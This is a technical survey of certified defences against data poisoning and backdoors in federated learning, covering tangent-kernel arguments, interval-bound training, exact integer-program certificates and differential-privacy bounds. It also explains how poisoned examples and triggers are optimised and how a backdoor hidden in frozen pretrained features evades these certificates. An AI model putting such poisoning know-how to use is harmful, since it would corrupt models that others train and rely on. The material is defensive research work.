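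For a linear layer, $H = 0$ and the error is zero. With any curvature, the error depends on $D$, so extending FLIP's theorem to deep networks in this way requires clipping. If the server clips every update to length $C$ before averaging, $D$ is at most $C$.

The convexity bound from the linear case shows how much error is tolerable. Writing $\hat a$ for the first-order estimate, the backdoor loss rises by at least

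$$p\cdot\hat a - \hat a_y - 2(1-p_y)\,e .$$

In the earlier three-class example, the first two terms gave 0.096 and the target's probability $p_y$ was 0.8. The bound still proves a rise if $e$ is below 0.24. With a defended step of length 0.1, this requires $H$ below about 2.3 when $D = 1$ and below 0.24 when $D = 10$.

The first-order change in a logit is at most $G\lVert\Delta w\rVert$, where $G$ is the length of that logit's gradient. The bound becomes vacuous once $H(D + \tfrac12\lVert\Delta w\rVert)$ is comparable to $G$, because the error can then cancel the whole estimated effect. In the chain of 18 scalar layers with all weights at 1, $G$ is about 4.2 and $H$ is already 17 at the starting point. The linear approximation therefore stops being informative once the weights have moved a distance of about 0.25, equivalent to changing each weight by 6%.

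### What width buys

That chain has one neuron per layer, and wider networks can be much closer to linear. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) explains why. It first shows that a model's kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters, so the question becomes how fast the curvature shrinks relative to the gradient as width grows.

Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and a single number as input:

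$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(w_i x).$$

The signs $v_i = \pm1$ stay fixed and training changes only the $w_i$. Each $w_i$ feeds its own neuron, so second derivatives that mix two weights are zero. The others are at most $\beta_\sigma x^2/\sqrt m$, where $\beta_\sigma$ is the largest second derivative of the activation function $\sigma$. The squared length of the gradient is an average over the neurons, so it does not shrink as neurons are added. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 cuts the bound on the second derivatives tenfold but leaves the gradient about as long as before.

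For deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, Liu and colleagues proved that the curvature falls as $1/\sqrt m$ up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. With high probability over random starting weights, this holds everywhere within any fixed distance $R$ of them, so the theorem is not limited to tiny movements. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves during training, but the whole weight vector moves a distance that does not shrink with width.

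A defender would have trouble turning this into numbers. The theorem needs a smooth activation such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. It covers logits but not softmax probabilities, and one narrow layer is enough to break it. The narrowest layers of a standard ResNet-18 have 64 channels, so $1/\sqrt m$ is only 1/8. The constants also grow quickly with depth. One of them is

$$L\,(L^2\lambda^{2L} + L\lambda^L + 1)$$

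for $L$ layers that each stretch their input by at most a factor $\lambda$. With ten layers it is 1,110 if $\lambda = 1$ and about a billion if $\lambda = 2$. Offsetting a billion through width alone would take layers of about $10^{18}$ neurons.

Where a usable bound on $H$ does exist, it also helps with the growth of small gaps between models. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of two parts:

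$$J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J \;+\; \sum_c (p_c - q_c)\,H_c ,$$

where $H_c$ is the Hessian of logit $c$. The first part never curves downwards, and the second has norm at most $2H$. For small enough steps, honest training therefore multiplies the gap between two models by at most $1 + 2\eta H$ per step. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $H = 0.5$, the gap grows at most 7.3 times in 200 steps. If a network 100 times wider brings $H$ down to 0.05, it grows at most 1.2 times. The general smoothness bound allowed a factor of 17,000 over the same number of steps.

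### Certifying an infinitely wide network

In the limit of infinite width the error disappears, and one line of work certifies that limit directly. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, used a known equivalence. An infinitely wide network trained with the soft-margin loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), a classical two-class method, that uses the network's tangent kernel. The SVM classifies a test input $t$ by the sign of

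$$\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where $m$ now counts the labelled training examples, $y_i = \pm1$ is the label of example $i$, and $Q_{ti}$ is the kernel between the example and the test input. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, each between zero and a fixed limit.

The attacker may alter the features of examples in an untrusted set, each by at most a stated amount, but not their labels. In the backdoor version, the attacker may also alter the test input. A certificate has to show that no permitted alteration, followed by retraining, flips the sign. This is a search over datasets in which each candidate requires a full training run, and Gosch and colleagues made it tractable in three steps.

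1. SVM training is a convex problem, so a known set of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. These replace the inner training run.
2. Some of those equations require one of two numbers to be zero. A variable that is either 0 or 1 selects which, and each labelled example needs two such variables.
3. The attacker affects training only through the kernel. Gosch and colleagues bound each kernel entry from above and below, then let the solver choose any values that respect those bounds.

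The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If its minimum is above zero, the prediction is certified. Step 3 may allow kernels that no real dataset could produce, so the method can fail to certify a safe prediction, but for the SVM it never certifies an unsafe one.

The experiments used graph neural networks, which classify each item in a network partly from the items linked to it. The datasets had very few labels. A two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML had 1,235 papers with ten labelled per class, and the full seven-class version had 2,995 papers with 20 labelled per class. Certifying one paper took seconds to a minute with two classes and up to ten hours with seven.

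Some predictions could still be certified when the attacker was able to slightly alter every labelled paper. A certificate that allows arbitrary changes would certify nothing in that case. Networks that used the citation links had higher certified accuracy than one that ignored them. When Gosch and colleagues attacked the same models, the certified bound was close to the result of the best attack for small alterations and looser for large ones.

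### Later certificates for flipped labels

Flipping a label leaves the kernel unchanged, so step 3 is unnecessary and the certificate can be exact. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) did this for the same kind of data in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. On two-class Cora-ML, certified accuracy against one flip among 20 labels (5%) was 79.1% for the most robust graph network, 52.8% for another, and 22.7% for the network that ignored links. Against four flips, no prediction was certified for any model.

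That last result assumes the attacker can flip different labels for each test paper, but a real attacker poisons the data once. When Sabanayagam and colleagues required the attacker to use the same four flips against 50 test papers, more than 40% of predictions were guaranteed not to change for every graph network they plotted. A backdoor attacker who wants a trigger to work on many inputs faces this harder problem.

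The integer program remains the bottleneck. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) finds that solving it is practical only up to two classes and 20 to 40 labels. The paper's method, which divides up the labels, roughly matches the exact certificate on two-class Cora-ML with 5% of labels flipped and beats it at 10%. Another method can beat an exact certificate because the certificate measures the true robustness of one model, and a different model may be more robust.

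Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, removed the integer program by setting the limit on the $\alpha_i$ very low. Every $\alpha_i$ then equals the limit regardless of the labels, and the prediction becomes a weighted vote of the training labels. The attacker does best by flipping the most influential votes first. If five examples contribute 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the total is 10. Flipping the largest brings the total to 0, and flipping the next makes it negative, so the prediction survives any single flip but not every pair.

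With this shortcut they certified some CIFAR-10 predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set. However, the network in that experiment had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. Its inputs came from a frozen image model trained without labels, and the certificate assumes that the attacker did not tamper with the unlabelled images used to train that model. A backdoor attacker usually changes the image as well as the label, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues list efficient certificates for altered features as an open problem.

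For networks of finite width $w$, these papers bound the difference between the network's output and the SVM's by a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with high probability. That ratio is 0.22 at width 1,000 and 0.09 at width 10,000. To certify a particular network, a defender would also need to know the constant, and the SVM's worst-case output would have to exceed zero by more than the difference.

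In federated learning, a server could treat each client's examples in turn as the untrusted set and keep the worst result, but it would need kernel values between examples held by different clients, which it can't see. The certificate also assumes that every client trains as prescribed, so it does not cover a client that chooses its update freely.

### Real networks leave their kernel behind

The main objection to treating a deep network as linear in its parameters is that practical networks learn features. Their gradients change substantially during training, so the kernel at the start of training describes the trained network poorly. Attack experiments by Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, show how much this matters for backdoors. They used a tangent kernel to predict how a network with about ten million parameters, which classified images as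 trucks or deer, would respond to poisoned images. They optimised ten images against that prediction and then trained the real network on them.

| How they chose the ten poisoned images | Attack success on the real network |
|---|---|
| Infinite-width kernel | 23.1% |
| Kernel at random starting weights | 11.3% |
| Kernel at the weights after clean training | 72.1% |
| No kernel: random trucks with the trigger added | 21.3% |

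Images designed with the first two kernels worked well against the kernel models, but against the network they did little better than random images, or worse. A defender who relies on either kernel model therefore has a valid proof about a model that responds to poison quite differently from the deployed network.

The third row indicates that, after training, the kernel at the current weights is a much better guide to what a little more training will do. This suits attacks that begin once the model has converged, as in FLIP's experiments. But the kernel still gives only a prediction, which can be far off. For a single poisoned image, the trained kernel predicted 85.2% attack success, while the real network gave 11.0%. The two were close only with 30 images, at 96.4% predicted and 90.7% actual. The kernel overestimated the danger here but may not always do so, and a certificate would still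 need a proved bound on the curvature.

### Training only the linear part

Work on federated learning has used tangent kernels mostly to study training without attackers. *FL-NTK* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proved that FedAvg can reach a global minimum of the training loss for sufficiently wide ReLU networks. *TCT* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) changed the training method so that clients first run ordinary FedAvg, then fix the network's gradients as features and train a linear model on them. The change was meant to help when clients hold very different data, which FedAvg handles poorly. The second stage is also convex, and it has no approximation error as long as the linear model itself is used.

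A simpler way to get exact linearity is to freeze a pretrained network and train only its last layer, often called a linear head. If the frozen part maps an input $x$ to a feature vector $h(x)$, the logits are $h(x)W$, and every formula for a linear layer holds with $h(x)$ in place of $x$.

Linearity alone does not keep the effect of poisoning small. Hayase and Oh derived what one poisoned example $x_p$ does to the prediction on a triggered input $x_a$ when a linear model fits its training data exactly. Let $v_p$ and $v_a$ be the parts of their feature vectors that no combination of the clean examples' features can reproduce. The prediction changes by

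$$\frac{v_p\cdot v_a}{\lVert v_p\rVert^2}\,\big(y_p - f(x_p)\big),$$

where $y_p$ is the poisoned label and $f(x_p)$ is the clean model's prediction. If the trigger is a tenth as strong in the features of the training example as in those of the test input, the fraction equals 10. A fainter training trigger makes the attack stronger, because the model has to move its weights further to fit the wrong label. Any useful bound therefore has to limit how far training can go.

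FedAvg can supply that limit. Suppose the server scales all feature vectors to length 1, so that no gradient of the head is longer than $\sqrt2$. A client that takes 30 steps of size 0.001, as in CRFL's MNIST setting, sends an update of length at most 0.042. Its poisoned and honest updates differ by at most 0.085, so if the client has a weight of 1/20, poisoning changes the global head by at most 0.0042. Because the loss is convex, later honest rounds cannot increase this difference.

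Voting with noise of 0.01 tolerates a gap of 0.0080 when the vote shares are 0.7 and 0.1. The certificate therefore holds for any trigger and any labels, even if the client poisons all its data. If the server also clips updates to 0.042, which never affects an honest client, the certificate holds for any update the attacker might send. It covers only one poisoned round, because a second could widen the gap to 0.0085.

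Low-rank adapters are a popular compromise between training only the head and training the whole network. Each large frozen matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that the clients train. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and rank 8, this leaves 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million, and adding noise of 0.025 to each parameter gives a noise vector of length 3.2 instead of 25. But because the model uses the product of $B$ and $A$, averaging them separately can cancel what the clients learned, as in the two-weight network.

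| What the clients train | Are the logits linear in it? |
|---|---|
| Last layer on frozen features | Yes |
| Linear model on a network's fixed gradients | Yes |
| Adapter on the last layer, with $A$ frozen | Yes |
| Adapter on the last layer, both factors | No, because the factors multiply |
| Adapters on earlier layers | Generally no, because non-linear layers follow |
| A whole wide network | Approximately, within a fixed distance of the start |

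The linear proofs apply exactly to the first three rows, but they cover only what the clients train. Suppose the frozen network already contains a backdoor that gives every triggered image the features of the target class. A head trained entirely by honest clients will then assign those images the target label. The certificate stays valid because no client changed the prediction, yet the attack succeeds every time. The dishonest contractor that Gu and colleagues describe could supply such a network. In the two-stage method of Yu and colleagues, malicious clients could build the backdoor themselves during the first stage, before the features are fixed.

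## Can every possible training run be enclosed by computation?

A defender can also follow a deep network through training without approximating it, by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Each weight gets a lower and an upper limit, and every operation in training turns valid limits into new valid limits. The final limits contain every model that an allowed attack could have produced. The method requires neither convexity nor a known smoothness constant. However, the limits move apart as training goes on, often until they are too wide to prove anything.

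### Intervals through one neuron

Interval bound propagation applies this idea to a network layer by layer. For example, suppose a single ReLU neuron has two inputs and a bias of 0.2. Earlier poisoning has left each weight uncertain by ±0.1, so the first lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the second in [−2.1, −1.9]. The first input is 1, and the attacker may set the second anywhere in [0.4, 0.6].

The first weight times its input lies in [0.9, 1.1]. For the second product, the extremes occur at the ends of the two intervals, so checking all four combinations gives [−1.26, −0.76]. Adding these and the bias gives [−0.16, 0.54], which the ReLU turns into [0, 0.54].

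These limits are as tight as possible because each uncertain number appears only once. Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range when a number appears more than once. If $x$ lies in [0, 1], then $x - x$ is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives [−1, 1]. Gradient descent repeats numbers at every step, since each gradient depends on the weights it updates.

### Carrying the box through training

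Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, extended interval bounds from finished networks to the training process. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), keeps one interval per parameter. Together the intervals form a box, which starts with zero width because the attacker does not choose the initial parameters. Each training step then goes as follows:

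1. AGT propagates the intervals for the parameters and the training inputs forward to the logits.
2. It applies the same arithmetic to backpropagation, which gives an interval for each example's gradient.
3. It bounds the average gradient over the batch, allowing for an attacker who controls up to $n$ of the examples.
4. It multiplies that interval by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameter box.

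Suppose the neuron above is the whole network, with output $z$, desired output 1 and loss $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$. The derivative of the loss is $z-1$, which lies in [−1, −0.46]. The ReLU's input may be negative or positive, so its derivative may be 0 or 1. Multiplying the two derivatives by the first input gives a gradient in [−1, 0] for the first weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step widens the weight's interval by 50%, from [0.9, 1.1] to [0.9, 1.2].

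The third stage depends on the attack. If the attacker can replace examples with anything, a single gradient could have any size, so AGT first truncates every entry of every gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. For each parameter, it then replaces each of the $n$ smallest upper limits in the batch with $\kappa$. With upper limits of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, $\kappa = 0.5$ and one replaced example, the average is at most (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.275. If the attacker can only alter examples slightly, AGT needs no truncation and adds the $n$ largest possible changes instead. In both cases it picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them.

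The box contains every reachable model for one fixed choice of starting parameters, data order and settings such as the learning rate. The limit $n$ applies to each batch, so the guarantee also covers an attacker who poisons $n$ examples in every batch.

The fourth stage gives especially loose bounds when the same number appears more than once in a calculation, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as independent. Let the loss be $\tfrac12\theta^2$, with $\theta$ in [0.9, 1.1] and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9, so the true range after one step is [0.81, 0.99]. Interval subtraction gives [0.79, 1.01], which is wider than the starting range. After 50 steps, the true range is about 0.005 times its original width, while the computed range is about 117 times its original width. AGT is valid for convex losses, but it cannot use the fact that gradient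 steps on them never move two models further apart.

### From the box to a backdoor

To certify a prediction, AGT propagates the final box and the test input through the network once more. For a backdoor, the input also becomes a set containing every trigger the attacker might use. Suppose this gives the following limits on the logits of a triggered image:

| Class | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
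| True label | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Target label | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Other | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The true label's lower limit exceeds both other upper limits, so no allowed combination of poisoning and trigger changes the prediction. The backdoor loss is lowest when the target logit is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits:

$$\ln\!\big(e^{2.0} + e^{1.0} + e^{-1.0}\big) - 1.0 \approx 1.35 .$$

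The opposite choice gives 4.07, so the backdoor loss lies between 1.35 and 4.07 for every model in the box. The fraction of test images that fail the prediction check is an upper bound on the attack success rate.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, call the width of this loss interval, here 2.72, the certified loss diameter. They proved that if two datasets each differ from the observed one in at most $k$ examples, the resulting models' losses on the input differ by at most this diameter. One of the two can be the observed dataset, so a server whose data may already contain $k$ poisoned examples can bound the difference between its model's backdoor loss and that of the clean model it never trained.

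They aimed to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. To do this, they average the diameters over a separate validation set and add a margin for sampling error. The same step could bound the average change in backdoor loss for a fixed trigger if the defender stamps the trigger on the validation images. Averages over clean images would be less informative, because a backdoor attacker can choose unusual inputs, and in a two-dimensional test the input with the largest certified change usually lay far from the data.

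### What the bounds certified

The 2024 experiments used small networks and short training runs, and three of the four trained only part of a model or used reduced inputs.

| Task | What AGT followed | Training length |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting household power use | A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | One pass over two million records, about 200 updates |
| MNIST with flipped labels | A classifier on 32 features extracted from each image | Three updates, each on the full dataset |
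| Normal or abnormal retinal scans | Dense layers only, after two pretrained convolutional layers | Two passes |
| Steering angle from a camera image | Dense layers only, after pretrained convolutional layers | Two passes |

On the power data, the error bounds remained useful even when the attacker could slightly alter every record. The bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks. Increasing the batch size tightened them, because a fixed number of poisoned records made up a smaller share of each batch.

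On MNIST, AGT gave stronger guarantees than a method based on randomized smoothing when the attacker flipped only a few labels. It never beat a method that trains 3,000 models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, but that method took about 20 hours and AGT took a few seconds.

For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues pretrained a network without one rare disease, then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 images, half of them from the new and possibly poisoned class. With around 500 images altered by up to 0.02 per pixel, certified accuracy fell to the accuracy the network had before fine-tuning. At that point, the certificate no longer guaranteed any benefit from the new data. Flipped labels alone had this effect at about 600 images, or 20% of the new class in each batch. (An appendix gives a different batch mix, which would make it a third.)

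The backdoor certificate was much weaker. Even with no poisoning, a test-time change of 0.009 per pixel (about two grey levels out of 255 if pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced certified accuracy to below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing on this two-class task. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's sensitivity to altered inputs, but loose bounds could also explain part of it. They note that tighter verification at test time would give stronger certificates.

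Training with AGT took up to about twice as long as usual in three of the experiments and nearly ten times as long on the retinal scans. To tighten the bounds on the forward pass, Sosnin and colleagues also computed them with CROWN, a method that traces linear limits back through the layers, and kept the tighter result for each quantity. Even so, the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, and cross-entropy with many classes is especially hard to bound.

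*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* applies AGT to hate-speech classifiers trained on the frozen outputs of language models with one to two billion parameters. Smaller clipping limits tightened the bounds. In a separate ImageNet test with a frozen ResNet-18, the bounds loosened as the trained part got deeper.

### When every example can change

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) develops a similar interval method for an attacker who can slightly alter every training example and the test input. Its experiments use fully connected networks trained on a two-dimensional toy dataset and on MNIST images of 1s and 7s.

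When training started from random weights, *FullCert* certified 75% of toy predictions against changes of up to 0.001, and 60% of digit predictions against changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel. Guessing would get about 50% right on either task. For pixels between 0 and 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level, far smaller than any trigger an ordinary image file could store. On the toy data, raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.1 cut a two-layer network's average certified accuracy from 82% to 37%.

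Lorenz and colleagues also found that interval training stops making progress once the box contains the best parameters. The gradient interval can then point both towards and away from them, so the bounds no longer show that training is approaching them. In their experiments, networks that started closer to the solution, after pretraining on 100 examples the attacker could not tamper with, ended with higher certified accuracy.

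### Exact answers for tiny models

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the intervals' width comes from the attacker and how much from the arithmetic. The test used a ten-parameter model trained on 128 examples for 14 updates, where the attacker could flip one label. It compared the intervals with mixed-integer programming, which the kernel certificates also use. Here the program describes the training run itself, and a solver searches for the largest and smallest possible value of each parameter.

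| Method | Total width of the ten intervals | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Exact within each update, with a box between updates | 198.5 | 290 |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact over the whole run | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The interval box was 22 times wider than necessary. Solving each update exactly removed less than half of the excess, because most of it came from replacing the set of reachable models with a box after every update, which allows combinations of parameter values that no single attack could produce. Trying every possible label flip confirmed that the exact limits were attainable.

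*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) goes further by expressing the poisoning, the training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the most damaging allowed attack and certifies that no other allowed attack does more damage. The certificate is exact for one initialisation and one data order. It applies to the model as trained, whereas the exact kernel certificates apply to an infinitely wide network.

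All the models in that paper have a single linear layer, and the largest training set has 320 examples. The formulation can describe ReLU layers, but each neuron adds an integer variable for every example at every step. It uses hinge or squared loss because this kind of program cannot express cross-entropy exactly.

With 100 training examples and an hour of computing, the solver found the provably worst attack only for five or fewer flipped labels. For more flips, it still gave a valid but looser bound. In all these experiments, interval-type methods certified 0% of test predictions, partly because the datasets were so small that each poisoned example had a large influence.

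### Carrying the box through federated rounds

The experiments above all train on one machine. *SparseFed* (2021) analyses how far poisoning can move a federated model and sparsifies gradients to limit that movement, but it does not use interval enclosures. The construction below was worked out for this report and is not a published result.

Let $B_t$ be a box containing every global model that the attack could have produced by round $t$. The server clips each update to length $C$ and averages $n$ of them with equal weights, and one client is malicious. Each honest client runs AGT on its own clean data, starting from the whole box instead of a single model. This gives a box $U_k(B_t)$ containing every update it could send. The next global model then lies in

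$$B_t + \frac1n \sum_{k\ \text{honest}} U_k(B_t) + \text{a ball of radius } \frac{C}{n},$$

where adding sets means adding every combination of their members. The ball covers any update the attacker might choose, so the malicious client need not train at all. A slightly larger box around this set becomes $B_{t+1}$.

For an honest client, $U_k(B_t)$ should be the sum of the intervals of its gradient steps. Subtracting the starting box from the finishing box would count the same uncertainty again, and the global box would roughly triple every round even if nobody trained. If clipping might shorten an honest update, the bounds must also cover the clipped versions.

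The server doesn't know which client is malicious, but AGT's rule for replaced examples also works for clients. For each parameter, the server drops the smallest of the $n$ reported upper limits and adds $C$ in its place. If the malicious client reports false limits, the bound may loosen but remains valid, because the $n-1$ largest reported limits add up to at least as much as the $n-1$ honest clients' limits.

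The method has considerable drawbacks. Clients have to download a box instead of a model and upload two limits per parameter along with the update. The server also has to see each client's limits separately, which secure aggregation would prevent, and those limits may reveal something about the client's data.

### How fast the federated box widens

Let $r_t$ be half the width of the widest interval in $B_t$. Suppose each local step widens the computed box by at most a factor $1+\eta\beta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ measures how fast the gradient intervals widen with the box. After $K$ local steps and averaging,

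$$r_{t+1} \le (1+\eta\beta)^K\, r_t + \frac{C}{n}.$$

This has the same form as the general recursion for non-convex training, but the interval version can grow even when the true gap shrinks. The table uses $C = 1$, $n = 100$ and $\eta\beta = 0.05$, and assumes the same known attacker in every round.

| Round | 1 local step | 5 local steps | 40 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
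| 2 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.086 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.379 | 495,000 |

The numbers are optimistic for a deep network, because $\beta$ grows as the box widens. Restricting the attacker to the first round helps only partly. With five local steps, the half-width still grows from 0.01 to 0.09 by round ten, because honest clients keep widening the box.

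Halving $C$ or doubling the number of clients halves every entry. Clipping also caps the growth, because no entry of a clipped update can exceed $C$ in size. In the last column, this cap takes effect in round four and reduces the final half-width to about 7.6. That is still hundreds of times larger than the starting weights in ResNet-18's largest layers, which are typically around 0.02.

Taking few local steps per round helps only if the total amount of training also falls. Spreading the last column's 400 steps over 400 rounds, one per round, would give about 60 million without the cap, because the attacker would contribute 400 times instead of ten. One-step updates are shorter, so the server could clip them harder, but a clipping limit 40 times smaller would still give 1.5 million.

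Fine-tuning a pretrained model is more promising because it needs fewer rounds. Freezing the early layers also stops their weights from becoming uncertain. As before, this assumes that nobody planted a backdoor in the pretrained part.

The box is also much looser than the clipping limit. Clipping keeps the total length of the attacker's push to at most 0.01 per round, but the box lets every parameter move by 0.01 at once. In a network the size of ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, this allows a push about 3,300 times longer. For a neuron with 4,608 inputs, each equal to 1, a clipped push changes the weighted sum by at most 0.68, while the box allows a change of 46.

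For a linear head on frozen features, convexity gives a much tighter bound than intervals do. If clipping never shortens an honest update, ten attacked rounds can separate the poisoned and clean versions of the 5,130-parameter ResNet-18 head by at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. With five local steps per round, the corners of the interval box lie about 27 from its centre. Intervals are therefore worth computing only when the trained part has hidden layers, though those layers also make the intervals looser.

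## Does adding noise to training give guarantees for any network?

Interval bounds enclose every model that an attack could produce, but for a deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything. With differential privacy, the server instead adds enough random noise during training that no single client can change the probability of any outcome by much, including the probability of a backdoored model.

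The method was invented to protect personal data. If a trained model is almost equally likely with or without one person's data, it reveals little about that person. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used the same property to limit what malicious clients can do. (Xie also led the work on CRFL.)

### Whole clients or single examples

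Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two neighbouring datasets. $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta .$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome that has a 10% chance on one dataset has a 6.1% to 16.5% chance on the other.

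In user-level privacy, neighbouring datasets can differ in all of one client's data. In sample-level privacy, which Xie and colleagues call instance-level, they differ in a single training example. User-level privacy implies sample-level privacy with the same $\epsilon$. Sample-level privacy implies only a weaker user-level guarantee, because a client with 500 examples can change all of them, which multiplies $\epsilon$ by 500.

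User-level and sample-level privacy also usually differ in where the noise is added. For user-level privacy, a trusted server clips each client's update and adds noise to the sum. For sample-level privacy, each client usually runs DP-SGD itself, clipping the gradient of every example and adding noise, so a malicious client can skip it.

### Why the architecture does not matter

In the user-level version of FedAvg, the server selects $m$ clients, clips their updates to length $S$ and computes

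$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac1m\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{clip}(u_i) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2S^2)\Big).$$

Adding one client moves the sum by at most $S$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma S$ in every direction. The privacy of one round depends on the ratio between the two and on how the server samples clients. It does not depend on the network, the loss or the trigger.

This proof can handle the honest clients' reaction to an attack without assuming convexity, which other proofs need. Because of the noise, the clean and poisoned runs can both arrive at exactly the same model after a round, only with slightly different probabilities. From that model, the honest clients behave identically in both runs, so the only new difference in the next round comes from the malicious client's update, even when the loss is non-convex.

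The guarantee from adding noise to training holds even if attackers take part in every round, whereas CRFL's covers an attack in only one. Privacy loss accumulates over the rounds, but careful accounting gives a bound on the total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Selecting clients at random lowers the bound further, because a client that misses most rounds has less influence.

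### From one malicious client to several

To compare datasets that differ in $k$ clients, change one client at a time, giving a chain $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_k$. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in E] \le e^{2\epsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in E] + (1+e^{\epsilon})\,\delta .$$

After $k$ steps, $\epsilon$ has become $k\epsilon$ and $\delta$ has become

$$\delta_k = \big(1 + e^{\epsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\epsilon}\big)\,\delta = \frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

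Under group privacy, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and four clients, the probability of an outcome can grow by a factor of 7.4, and the failure allowance is 9.8 times larger than for one client.

Replacing an honest update can move the sum by $2S$, twice as far as adding or removing one. Xie and colleagues use $S$ in their accounting, although their attackers replace honest data. Counting each malicious client as two changes, a removal and an addition, would roughly halve the numbers of clients they certify.

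### Certifying a prediction

Since training is random, the theorems are about the average behaviour of the models it could produce. Let $F_c(D)$ be the average probability that these models assign to class $c$ on a test input. The prediction is the class $A$ with the highest average, and $B$ is the runner-up.

The privacy inequality also holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. One malicious client can therefore lower $F_A$ to no less than $(F_A-\delta)/e^{\epsilon}$ and raise $F_B$ to no more than $e^{\epsilon}F_B+\delta$. The prediction cannot change if

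$$F_A > e^{2\epsilon}F_B + (1+e^{\epsilon})\,\delta .$$

Substituting the group-privacy values and solving for $k$ gives the general theorem. The prediction is the same for every attack by $k$ clients as long as

$$k < K = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\epsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\epsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

For example, let $F_A = 0.9$, $F_B = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.0029$, the value that Xie and colleagues used for images. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $K$ is 2.16, so the certificate covers two malicious clients. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it covers four, provided the extra noise leaves the confidences unchanged. In practice, more noise brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together, so the best $\epsilon$ is a compromise.

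Even if every model were completely certain of its answer, the theorem could certify predictions against at most five malicious clients at this $\delta$ when $\epsilon = 0.5$, and only one when $\epsilon = 2$. When $\epsilon$ is above about 5.8, it cannot certify any prediction against even one.

### A floor under the backdoor loss

The second theorem concerns what Xie and colleagues call attack inefficacy, a measure of how badly the attack works. For a backdoor, they use the backdoor loss. Let $C(\theta)$ be this loss for a trained model $\theta$, and $J(D)$ its average over the randomness of training on $D$. If $C$ always lies between 0 and $\bar C$, then with $k$ malicious clients and the group-privacy allowance $\delta_k$,

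$$J(D') \;\ge\; \max\Big\{0,\; e^{-k\epsilon}\big(J(D) - \delta_k\,\bar C\big)\Big\},$$

$$J(D') \;\le\; \min\Big\{\bar C,\; e^{k\epsilon}J(D) + \delta_k\,\bar C\Big\}.$$

To prove the lower bound, write the average loss as an integral of probabilities and apply group privacy to each one:

$$J(D)=\int_0^{\bar C}\Pr[C(M(D))>a]\,da \;\le\; e^{k\epsilon}J(D') + \delta_k\,\bar C .$$

Rearranging gives the result. Swapping $D$ and $D'$ gives the upper bound.

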